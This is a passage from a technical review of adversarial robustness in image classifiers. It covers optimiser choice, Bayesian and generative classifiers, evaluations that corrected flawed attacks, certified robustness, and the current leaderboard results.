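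Two linear classifiers can be equally robust even if they are most sensitive to different frequencies. Suppose one has a weight of 1 on a low-frequency pattern and 3 on a high-frequency one, and the other has these weights swapped. The most damaging l2 perturbation has 90% of its energy at the high frequency for the first classifier and 10% for the second. Both classifiers have the same robust radius for inputs with the same score.

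### Texture, shape and models of the visual cortex

Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture where people rely on shape. Without changing the architecture, they increased the networks' shape bias by training on images whose original textures had been replaced with the styles of paintings. This made the networks more robust to distortions such as noise, which are a much weaker test than an attack. A classifier that relies on shape can still be easy to fool, as Shah and colleagues' networks were when they relied on the digit in a joined image.

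Dapello and colleagues (2020) put a fixed model of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, at the front of standard convolutional networks and reported greater robustness to attacks. Their model includes random noise that imitates the variability of real neurons. Such noise can protect a network, but it can also cause gradient-based attacks to miss adversarial examples that exist, so the measured benefit depends on how well the attack accounts for the noise.

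### Multi-resolution inputs and layer ensembles

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) also takes inspiration from human vision. People see an object through a stream of slightly different images as their eyes move, whereas a classifier normally gets one sharp image. The paper's network instead receives four copies of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, enlarged to the same size and stacked together. Each copy has its own random noise, shift and changes in contrast and colour. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this a "multi-resolution prior".

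They also changed how the network produces its classification. When an attack made a network classify a dog as a car, its intermediate layers often still represented a dog. They therefore trained a separate classifier on each of several layers and combined the outputs with a rule that prevents a single layer's very confident output from determining the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan used a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet. They reported that, without adversarial training, the network had robust accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, comparable to the best adversarially trained models. Light adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%. Image changes that fooled the network also tended to look like the target class, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model with this property will generally be robust.

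Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the classifier again with the published code and tested it on 100 images from each dataset. The averages over ten runs were:

| Test at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best attack designed for this classifier | 10.9% | 13.6% |

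The random changes to the input and the rule for combining layers produced misleading gradients, which accounted for most of the apparent robustness. A check by Zhang and colleagues could have revealed the problem earlier. They modified the classifier so that every input was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation passed this check only 60% of the time.

The first version of this re-evaluation mistakenly used perturbations up to ten times larger than the limit. Fort found the error, and the figures above come from the corrected version. The adversarially trained models were not public, so Zhang and colleagues could not test the claims of 78% and 51%.

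The new design did change what the network learned. Its gradients still resembled recognisable objects, and its remaining 11% robust accuracy may be a real gain over ordinary networks, which have almost none at this attack size. But the result contradicts the proposal that interpretable perturbations imply robustness. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier defence, ME-Net, also had interpretable gradients but only modest robustness. They list "biologically-inspired" visual processing among the ideas that had failed in previous defences.

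### SGD against adaptive methods in ordinary training

Changing the optimiser is a cleaner experiment than changing the architecture, because the classifier has the same form whichever optimiser trained it. In *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023) trained the same networks on seven image datasets with SGD, Adam and RMSProp, an older method that, like Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight. They tried a wide range of step sizes for each optimiser and kept the network with the highest validation accuracy. They used no weight decay.

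On the datasets below, the three optimisers' accuracies on unaltered images differed by less than 0.6 points. Their robust accuracies differed much more:

| Dataset and l-infinity attack size | SGD | Adam | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 31.5% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.03 | 22.3% | 5.3% | 16.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 21.3% | 13.9% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
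| SVHN (house numbers), 4/255 | 17.0% | 12.4% | 11.3% |
| Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes), 2/255 | 14.3% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Networks trained with SGD were also the most robust in nearly all the tests with l2 attacks and random noise. These results are more reliable than those for the multi-resolution classifier, because Ma and colleagues used attacks from Croce and Hein's work, and the networks they tested had no random component or unusual output rule that could hide the gradients.

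The choice of optimiser has a small effect on robustness on CIFAR-10. If we interpolate between the attack sizes that Ma and colleagues tested, Adam's robust accuracy falls to 21% at about 1.8/255, while SGD's falls to that level at 2/255. At 4/255, half the standard attack size, all three networks fail almost completely. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's values using averages over each training batch, mattered just as much. Ma and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, and adding it reduced SGD's robust accuracy at 2/255 from 21.3% to 9.1%, and Adam's from 13.9% to 3.8%.

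Ma and colleagues trace the difference to frequencies that are unnecessary for the task. Removing more than half of the frequency components from the training images had little effect on test accuracy. Random noise in the lowest frequency band harmed all three networks about equally. Noise at higher frequencies did much more damage to the networks trained with Adam and RMSProp.

They explain this with linear models and sign gradient descent, which resembles both adaptive methods. Suppose every training input is a multiple of (10, 1), and the point (10, 1) should get a score of 101. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves the weights along (10, 1) and ends at (10, 1), a vector of length 10.05. Sign gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and ends near (9.2, 9.2), a vector of length 13. Both solutions fit the data perfectly, but the second is 29% more sensitive to l2 changes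 because, unlike the first, it gives weight to a direction in which the data never varies.

The effect can be much smaller. In Ma and colleagues' simulation with three frequencies, one of which was absent from the data, the adaptive solution's worst-case squared error under l2 attacks was about 15% higher than gradient descent's, which corresponds to only about 7% more sensitivity. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) also shows, for a constructed learning problem, that SGD finds a more robust solution than adaptive methods against both l2 and l-infinity attacks.

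Neither comparison establishes which optimiser gives more robustness to l1 attacks. In the example with the point (10, 1), the largest weight is 10 after gradient descent and 9.2 after sign gradient descent, so sign gradient descent gives a classifier that is slightly more robust in l1. This agrees with the margin theorems for linear classifiers. Testing only in l2 and l-infinity could therefore make SGD's advantage look more general than it is.

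For deep networks, Ma and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes, by multiplying the limits for each layer. SGD had the lowest limit on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, the limit was 40.4 for SGD and 41.9 and 41.7 for the other two optimisers, while the average accuracy under noise and attacks was 55.7% for SGD and 45.3% for Adam. The limit is too loose to explain a difference in accuracy of that size by itself.

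### Optimisers under adversarial training

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared SGD, Muon and AdamW (a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step) under adversarial training. They also tested sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) on two of the networks. SAM computes each gradient after a small change to the weights chosen to increase the loss, which steers training towards solutions that tolerate such changes.

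These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training with l-infinity attacks of 8/255, the size also used in the tests. Each figure comes from the version of the network that did best on a small validation set during training:

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (convolutional) | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% | |
| WideResNet-34-10 (convolutional) | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
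| WideResNet-34-20 (convolutional) | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% | |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% | 28.1% |
| ViT-L (transformer) | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% | |

Muon did best on the two large convolutional networks, and SGD on the other three. Training with AdamW largely failed on the transformers, and its ViT-B network classified only 18% of unaltered images correctly, so these results are not evidence that AdamW tends to produce fragile boundaries. Yan and colleagues list one starting step size for all the convolutional networks and another for the transformers, with a special setting for AdamW on ViT-L, so some of the differences may reflect how well these settings suited each optimiser.

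Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet against l-infinity and l1 attacks together and tested it on 2,000 images. Robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks was 22.2% with SGD, 19.0% with Muon and 7.6% with AdamW. SGD worked with a starting step size of 1, whereas the other two needed 0.0001. They think Muon could improve with more tuning at this scale.

Muon's gain in one norm sometimes came with a loss in another. When WideResNet-34-10 was trained against l-infinity attacks, Muon's robust accuracy in that norm was 2.6 points higher than SGD's, but its accuracy under l1 attacks was 4.9%, compared with 8.0% for SGD and 10.4% for SAM. When training included both kinds of attack, 40.6% of test images withstood attacks in all the tested norms with SAM, compared with between 37% and 38% with the other three optimisers. SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, and in one comparison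 its training took 12% longer than Muon's.

The length of training can matter more than the optimiser. A WideResNet-34-20 trained with Muon against both attack types withstood every tested attack on 39.2% of images at its best point in training, but this fell to 11.1% by the end, almost entirely because of l1 attacks. With SGD, the figure fell from 36.5% to 33.3%, so Muon was ahead when each network was at its best but far behind at the end of training.

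Yan and colleagues' theory concerns the spectral norm, or largest stretching factor, of each weight matrix. Multiplying these norms across layers limits how fast a simple feedforward network's output can change. Muon's updates have a spectral norm of about 1, so with step size η and weight decay λ,

‖Wₜ₊₁‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)·‖Wₜ‖ + η(1 + ε)

where ε is a small approximation error. Weight decay shrinks the matrix and the update can enlarge it. The two effects balance at (1 + ε)/λ, so a matrix that starts below this value stays below it.

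With λ = 0.0005, the upper bound on each layer's spectral norm is about 2,200. The largest spectral norms that Yan and colleagues measured were between about 1 and 55. If ten layers each reached a norm of 2,000, the product would be about 10³³, which is too large to give a useful guarantee about the robust radius. Yan and colleagues therefore present the theorem as a result about stability during training, and acknowledge that SGD often ends with smaller norms than Muon.

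The measured norms do not explain the ranking either. On PreActResNet-18, AdamW had the smallest spectral norms but also the lowest robust accuracy in l-infinity. The ratio of a matrix's largest to smallest stretching factor fits the ranking on that network better, since it rose to about 50 with AdamW and stayed near 5 with SGD and Muon. But a correlation across three optimisers cannot show that this ratio causes the difference in robustness.

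The CIFAR-10 ranking also needs a stronger test. Yan and colleagues' main evaluation used a single gradient attack with ten steps. Their "AutoAttack" figures for WideResNet-34-10 are identical to the main ones for all three optimisers, so a stronger set of attacks is very unlikely to have produced them. Two further attacks with 100 steps were less effective than the original on that network, so they do not tighten the estimates. AdamW's failure on transformers is too large for a better attack to reverse, but the gaps of two or three points between SGD, Muon and SAM could change under a stronger attack or in repeated training runs.

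## Classifiers with an explicit prior: Bayesian networks and generative models

Some researchers have tried to specify a classifier's prior explicitly, rather than change it indirectly through a new optimiser or activation function. They express it either as a distribution over the network's weights or as a model of how each class produces its images. A more recent approach learns the prior from thousands of related tasks. Such classifiers should give the most direct test of whether a better prior improves robustness, but several early ones appeared robust because the attacks used to test them were faulty.

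### Averaging over many networks

An ordinary network makes its predictions with one setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of many settings, each counted according to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = the average of p(y | x, w) over weights w drawn from P(w | D)

The prior P(w) is usually a Gaussian centred on zero, the same prior that weight decay implies. Training with weight decay searches for the single most probable weight vector, whereas a Bayesian network also uses less probable ones.

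Nobody can calculate the posterior of a realistic network exactly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest because, given unlimited time, its samples follow the true posterior. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. Monte Carlo dropout takes even less computation. It switches off random neurons at prediction time and treats each resulting network as a sample.

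Averaging networks might help because networks that agree on the data can disagree elsewhere, which would make their average uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. The arbitrary tilts of their decision boundaries may also cancel. In the two-point example, lines tilted by 84 degrees in opposite directions have weight vectors (1, 9.5) and (1, −9.5), which average to (1, 0), the weight vector of the upright line.

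### Conditions that rule out adversarial examples

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, turned the idea that averaged predictions can be unsure into a theorem. They count an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier confidently misclassifies it, for example by giving the wrong class a probability above 0.9.

Gal and Smith's theorem has two conditions. The architecture must ignore every transformation that leaves the class unchanged, such as a small shift of an image. The network must also be unsure about every input that isn't close to a training point or to a transformed copy of one. "Unsure" means that the sampled networks disagree. Gal and Smith measure this disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half the networks give "plus" a probability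 of 0.99 and half give it 0.01, the difference is 0.92 bits. If every network gives 0.5, it is zero, because learning more about the weights would not settle the label.

The proof begins with the training points, which the network labels correctly with certainty. Because the network's output is continuous, its prediction stays confident and correct within some small ball around each point. The second condition makes the prediction unconfident outside all these balls, so no input can receive a confident wrong label.

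The theorem depends heavily on its conditions, and Gal and Smith stress that they did not prove that any network meets them. The balls can also be tiny, so the theorem gives no lower limit on the robust radius. A slight change to a photograph could still make the network's prediction uncertain and its most probable label wrong.

One test of the conditions used artificial images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 whose true probability density could be calculated. Images became less probable as an attack altered them, and an HMC network was more uncertain about less probable images. A strong gradient attack of size 0.1 changed 14% of the HMC network's labels, compared with 52% for an ordinary network. At size 0.2, it changed 32% and 97%, respectively.

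The comparison with random noise makes these numbers less convincing. Noise of the same two sizes changed 10% and 23% of the HMC network's labels but only 3% of the ordinary network's, so the HMC network was worse at resisting noise. The attack did little more damage to it than noise did. The network may have had few adversarial examples, or the attack may have missed them because it computed each gradient from a newly sampled network.

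Approximations that need less computation clearly failed the second condition. Gal and Smith found "holes" in a dropout network, regions far from the data where the network was confident, and used them to generate meaningless images that it classified with high confidence. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, five combined networks were better than one at flagging attacked images, scoring 0.77 instead of 0.63 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

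### Gradients that cancel on average

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) proved that, under idealised conditions, the loss gradient with respect to the input averages to zero over the posterior. An attack that follows this average gradient therefore has no direction to move in.

Suppose all inputs lie on a smooth surface in pixel space. With unlimited data, a very wide, fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on that surface. Moving along the surface then doesn't change the loss, so any remaining gradient must be perpendicular to the surface. For each network with such a gradient, Carbone and colleagues construct another that agrees with it on the data but has the opposite gradient. Both networks fit the data equally well, so under an uninformative prior they have the same posterior weight, and their gradients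 cancel in the posterior average.

*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2022 follow-up, proves a similar result for Gaussian processes and infinitely wide networks. It also emphasises that the average over sampled networks can resist gradient attacks even if every one of those networks is vulnerable.

A zero gradient is a weaker guarantee than a large robust radius. If the score at distance t from the surface is 1 − 100t², its slope at t = 0 is zero, yet it crosses the decision boundary at t = 0.1. An attacker who starts from a slightly shifted input, or who doesn't use gradients, could still find that point.

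Carbone and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and on images of clothing. The average gradients shrank towards zero as they added posterior samples. Under l-infinity changes of 0.1, an HMC network labelled 96% of digits correctly after a one-step gradient attack and 97% after PGD, but only 85% after random changes of the same size. They took this as evidence that the gradient attacks were ineffective. It is also evidence that these attacks were far from the worst case, because the worst change must do at least as much damage as a random one.

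### What corrected attacks found

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind this and other claims, and found several mistakes.

A common error was to apply the softmax twice, which turns scores into probabilities. Standard attack software takes raw scores and applies the softmax itself, but Bayesian networks usually output probabilities already. With ten classes, a second softmax reduces a probability of 100% to 23%, which distorts the loss that the attack is designed to increase. Carbone and colleagues' networks also produced such large scores that many gradients rounded to zero, the same fault that had made tests of other defences misleading.

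Another mistake was to attack the average loss of the sampled networks instead of the loss of their average prediction. Suppose there are three networks and two classes. Reducing one network's probability for the correct class to a billionth, while the others stay at 0.99, gives an average loss of 6.9. The average probability is still 0.66, so the predicted label doesn't change. Reducing all three to 0.4 changes the label but gives an average loss of only 0.9. An attack that maximizes the average loss would therefore make the first change, even though only the second changes the label.

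With these faults corrected, the MNIST results were very different:

| Network and attack | Reported accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one-step attack | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, one-step attack | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Feng and colleagues then trained their own Bayesian networks with HMC, dropout and two kinds of variational inference. Under a standard l-infinity attack of 0.3 on MNIST, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 0.6% for an HMC network and to 1.1% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the networks trained with dropout or variational inference all fell to between 4% and 6%, about the same as an ordinary network. The Bayesian networks had no significant advantage under smaller attacks either.

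The networks' uncertainty did not reliably reveal attacks. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of attacked and unaltered images, let each network reject the images it was least sure about, and averaged its accuracy over all rejection rates. Perfect detection would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and rejecting every unaltered image first 12.5%. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the score to between 20% and 23%, so the networks were usually more confident about the attacked images than the unaltered ones, although the attack was not designed to make them confident. HMC did somewhat better on MNIST, at 63%, which fits Gal and Smith's observation that it leaves fewer holes than dropout, but it scored 48% on images of clothing.

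In *Comment on Adv-BNN*, Zimmermann (2019) tested a defence that combines Bayesian averaging with adversarial training, using an attack that accounted for the network's randomness. The defence was not significantly more robust than an adversarially trained ordinary network, and was less robust to large changes to the input.

### Why the averaging argument fails in practice

Feng and colleagues show that real networks don't satisfy the conditions of Carbone and colleagues' theorem closely enough to be robust, though they don't dispute the theorem itself. Poor approximation of the posterior can't be the whole reason, because the HMC networks were about as fragile as the others. Real networks also depart from the theorem's conditions because they and their training sets are finite, and because the usual prior is not the idealised one.

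*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson et al., 2021) identified a problem with the Gaussian prior. In directions where the training inputs never vary, such as the always-black corner pixels of MNIST digits, the weights in every posterior sample are still random draws from the prior.

Averaging cancels these random weights in a linear classifier, but generally not in a ReLU network. Suppose a neuron receives 1 from the digit itself, plus s·g from corner pixels that are no longer black, where g is a standard normal variable that differs between posterior samples. The neuron's average output is the mean of max(0, 1 + s·g). At s = 0 this equals 1 and has zero slope, as in the cancellation theorem. But it rises to 1.08 at s = 1 and to 2.5 at s = 5, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. The average prediction can therefore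 respond to pixels that carried no information in training, even though its gradient on the training data is zero.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this with corrupted images rather than adversarial attacks. An HMC network classified 44% of heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary network, although the HMC network was over five percentage points more accurate on unaltered photographs. Ordinary training with weight decay did better on the corrupted images because it shrinks unused weights towards zero. Priors with heavier tails than the Gaussian did not solve the problem.

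They then designed a prior to fit the data. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the first-layer weights have the prior

w ~ N(0, αΣ + εI)

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a very small constant. A direction in which the inputs vary a lot gets a broad prior, and one in which they never vary gets a prior of variance ε, which keeps its weights close to zero. In effect, this is a prior against the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described. It improved accuracy on most kinds of corruption, but without tests against attacks, its effect on the robust radius is unknown.

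Random weights in unused directions probably explain only part of the fragility. Dropout and variational inference largely avoid this problem, but Feng and colleagues' attacks succeeded against them just as easily. Ordinary networks are also fragile, even though weight decay removes many of these weights.

Narrowing the Gaussian prior doesn't reliably help either. Blaas and Roberts (2021), in *The Effect of Prior Lipschitz Continuity on the Adversarial Robustness*, trained small variational networks on 5,000 images with different prior variances. A narrower prior gave functions with gentler slopes, as they had proved it should. But on MNIST, accuracy under l-infinity attacks of 0.1 was 24% with a variance of 0.1, 31% with 1 and 21% with 10. On clothing images it was below 9% throughout. With a variance of 0.01, the networks failed to learn and gave nearly every image the same prediction.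 The robust radius depends on the gap between class scores as well as on the slope, and a narrow prior can reduce both. This could explain the results, but Blaas and Roberts thought it less likely because the loss under attack mostly fell with the slope.

Better sampling would also take a lot of compute. Izmailov and colleagues needed several hours on eight high-end GPUs to run HMC for even a small convolutional network.

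### Modelling each class instead of the boundary

A generative classifier places its assumptions on the images. It learns p(x | y), the probability density of images within each class, and assigns an input to the class with the largest value of

p(x | y) · p(y)

where p(y) is how common the class is. By Bayes' rule, this is also the most probable class given the image.

An ordinary classifier learns only how the label depends on the image, so training barely constrains the labels it gives to inputs far from the data. A generative classifier has a density for each class at every possible input, and these densities determine the label. For example, if each class consists of a set of clean images plus equal Gaussian noise, log p(x | y) falls with the squared distance to the nearest clean image. The classifier then assigns an unfamiliar input to roughly the nearest class. Richardson and Weiss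 showed that such a classifier can be very robust, unless one class is much thinner than another in some direction.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a classifier of this type, which they called analysis by synthesis. It has a separate variational autoencoder for each of the ten digits. The useful part here is the decoder G_c, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of digit c. To classify an image x, the method searches for the z that gives the best explanation under each digit, by maximising

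−(penalty for an unusual z) − ‖G_c(z) − x‖² / (2σ²)

where σ² is the assumed variance of the noise in each pixel. It picks the digit with the highest result. An autoencoder normally has a second network that guesses z from the image, but an attacker could fool that network too, so Schott and colleagues replaced it with a direct search.

This structure limits what an attacker can do. If we ignore the penalty on z, an l2 change of length ε can increase the image's distance from the best reconstruction from the correct digit by at most ε, and reduce its distance from the best one from any other digit by at most ε. If those distances start at 2 and 6, the label can't change until they meet, at ε = 2. Schott and colleagues derived a similar bound that includes the penalty. That bound holds only if the search finds the closest reconstruction from every wrong digit.

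Schott and colleagues tested analysis by synthesis with many attacks, including some that use no gradients and one designed for this classifier, which moves the image towards the best reconstruction from a wrong digit. They reported the best robustness on MNIST at the time for l2 changes and for changes to a small number of pixels. For l-infinity changes of size 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did better, but at 0.35 it did worse than a version of analysis by synthesis that rounds each pixel to black or white. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network only against l-infinity attacks, and Schott and colleagues found that it was as easy to fool with l2 changes as an undefended network. Most of the attacks that fooled analysis by synthesis moved the image towards a shape that people would also find ambiguous.

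The classifier needs more than 80,000 decoder evaluations to label one small image, because it tries 8,000 values of z for each of the ten digits and then takes 50 gradient steps from the best one. An ordinary network needs a single pass. The method also relies on a good model of each class, which is much easier to learn for centred, black-and-white digits than for photographs.

Several other defences used a generative model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier labelled it. Schott and colleagues explain that attackers defeated these defences because many adversarial examples already look like normal images, and the classifier that makes the final decision is as fragile as before.

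### Diffusion models and shortcuts

Diffusion models can represent photographs far better than small autoencoders. They learn to predict the noise in a noisy image, and a model trained with class labels can make a separate prediction for each class. A classifier built from such a model adds random noise to the input at many levels, predicts the noise under each class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error. If the errors at different noise levels are suitably weighted, their average gives a bound on log p(x | y), so the method approximates the same rule as analysis by synthesis.

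The amount of computation grows with the number of classes. With 100 noisy copies, the model needs 1,000 passes for ten classes and 100,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Testing is also difficult because the score is an average over random noise, so an attack that uses too few samples or the wrong average can fail for the same reasons as the early attacks on Bayesian networks.

Generative classifiers also have less reason to depend on a single easy feature. In Shah and colleagues' joined images, a digit and a photograph each identify the class, and ordinary networks used only the digit. If the two parts are independent within each class, a generative classifier adds their evidence:

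log p(x | y) = log p(digit | y) + log p(photograph | y)

If an attack makes the digit favour the wrong class by 20 units while the photograph still favours the correct one by 50, the label doesn't change. But this depends on an accurate model of the photograph. Most of log p(x | y) reflects details that have little to do with the class, so even a small relative error in it can be larger than the difference between classes.

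### Certificates from clusters of features

It may be easier to model the features that a pretrained network extracts from photographs than the photographs themselves. In May 2026, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, used an image encoder derived from CLIP and trained it further so that the features of each class would be close to normally distributed. They then estimated a mean μᵢ, a covariance Σᵢ and a frequency πᵢ for each class, and gave a feature vector z the score

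−(z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ) − log det Σᵢ + 2 log πᵢ

This score is twice the logarithm of p(z | y)·p(y) plus a constant, so the class with the highest score is Bayes-optimal if the features are normally distributed.

The formula also gives a robust radius. If two classes have identity covariance, equal frequencies and means 4 apart, a point at the mean of one class has a score of 0 for that class and −16 for the other. The difference between the scores shrinks by 8 per unit moved towards the other mean, so the feature vector can move by 2 before the label changes. If a change to the photograph moves its features at most L times as far, the photograph's radius is 2/L.

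Real features only approximate this model. Emmanouilidis and colleagues proved that certified accuracy falls by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the true distribution of features differs from the fitted one. A divergence of 0.02 lowers certified accuracy by at most ten percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 the bound allows a drop of 100 points and so guarantees nothing.

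On CIFAR-10, they report 90.1% accuracy on unaltered images, with certified accuracies of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% for l2 changes of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The best earlier results in their comparison were 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5%. On ImageNet, they compare their method with two defences that remove noise with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier labels the image:

| Method | Certified accuracy, l2 change of 1 | l2 change of 2 | Minutes per image |
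|---|---|---|---|
| DensePure (diffusion) | 67.0% | 42.2% | 36.5 |
| Denoising with a pretrained diffusion model | 54.3% | 29.5% | 25.6 |
| Gaussian clusters of features | 45.7% | 31.1% | 2.7 |

The certified figures from Emmanouilidis and colleagues are not strict proofs about the whole classifier, because they rely on an estimate of L made by sampling the encoder's behaviour near each image. If that estimate is lower than the true value, the certified radius is too large. The encoder had also already been through adversarial training, so the results don't show how much robustness comes from the Gaussian model alone.

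### Priors learned from many tasks

A learner can learn a prior from similar problems instead of having one chosen by hand. For example, a transformer pretrained on many tasks can classify a new input using labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning. The pretraining determines how the transformer turns the examples into a classifier, as a prior does.

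*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proved that a prior learned this way can be as robust as possible for a certain family of tasks. In each task, the two classes have normally distributed inputs with opposite means. The tasks share the same mean μ and covariance Σ, except that each task is rotated at random. During pretraining, an attacker leaves the examples in the prompt unaltered but moves the input to be classified by an l2 distance of up to δ, which must be less than the length of μ.

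Before rotation, the classifier with the lowest error under attack has the weights

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where τ is zero without an attack and increases with δ. Take the earlier example of two coordinates with means of 1 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 1 and 0.05, where the best weights without an attack are 1 and 40. For an attack of 0.13, τ is about 0.1 and the weights become nearly equal. Accuracy under that attack rises from about 46% to 82%, while accuracy on unaltered inputs falls from 99% to 87%.

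The theorem covers linear transformers, a simplified type without the softmax in its attention layers. Each layer can multiply a vector by the covariance of the examples in the prompt, so L layers can combine μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. The best weights are a combination of the first r of these, where r is the number of distinct variances among the directions in which μ has a component. In the two-coordinate example r is 2, so two layers are enough. If the transformer has at least r layers and pretraining finds the minimum of the adversarial loss, its error on a new task exceeds the lowest possible robust error by at most an amount proportional to

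1/√T + 1/N

where T is the number of pretraining tasks and N is the number of examples in the prompt.

Kumano proved that, with ordinary pretraining, the same transformer remains worse than the best robust classifier when r is at least 2, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Both versions have the same architecture and are given the same kind of examples, so the difference comes from the priors they learned. Still, the robust prior came from adversarial training, done during pretraining instead of on each task.

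The theorem makes restrictive assumptions. New tasks differ from the old ones only by a rotation, the inputs are always normally distributed, and training finds the best weights. Kumano proved that gradient flow finds them only for a two-layer transformer with r of at most 2, in which training adjusts a single matrix.

Some of the benefit carried over to photographs. Kumano trained six-layer transformers, which used ordinary attention, to tell pairs of image classes apart and tested them on classes that had not appeared in training. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 78.0% to 74.6%.

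A classifier with the learned prior still needs data about the new task. Kumano proved that, in one setting, ordinary classification needs only one example to come within a fixed margin of the lowest possible error, while robust classification needs a number proportional to √d, where d is the dimension. Schmidt and colleagues had found the same gap for learners trained from scratch.

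## What is observed in large trained models

Since Mądry and colleagues' work in 2017, researchers have trained much larger networks on up to billions of images, and some have combined this scale with adversarial training. This has greatly improved robustness, but the best networks on the leaderboard still fail on a quarter or more of the images in the standard l-infinity tests.

### Current records

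RobustBench, the leaderboard built on AutoAttack, had no model newer than 2024 when Bunzel surveyed it in July 2026. The top model in each category used MeanSparse, which makes a trained network's features sparser around their average values. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported a vision transformer that came within a third of a point of the CIFAR-10 record and was more accurate on unaltered images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*).

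| Test | Model | Year | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | ViT-L/2 transformer | 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 2024 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, MeanSparse | 2024 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | Swin-L transformer, MeanSparse | 2024 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

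In 2025, *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* reported 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, a result that is not on the leaderboard. If the attack size was also 4/255, this is more than nine points above the leaderboard's best.

*Double Visual Defense* (2025) used adversarial training throughout the pretraining of a CLIP model on web data, whereas earlier work had used it only to fine-tune a pretrained model. The resulting model's robustness on ImageNet was about 20% higher than that of the best previous adversarially trained CLIP models.

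Human robust accuracy is hard to measure in the same way because an attacker cannot compute gradients through a person, but a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives an indirect comparison. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises with network and dataset size but levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. A perfect score at 8/255 may therefore be the wrong target, but the current record is still about 15 points below 90%.

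### Where the gains come from

Wu and colleagues' experiments suggest that training data matters most. They adversarially trained a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a diffusion model. With real images only, its accuracy was 57% under a 40-step PGD attack and 77% on unaltered images. When nine tenths of the training images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones, these accuracies rose to 74% and 94%.

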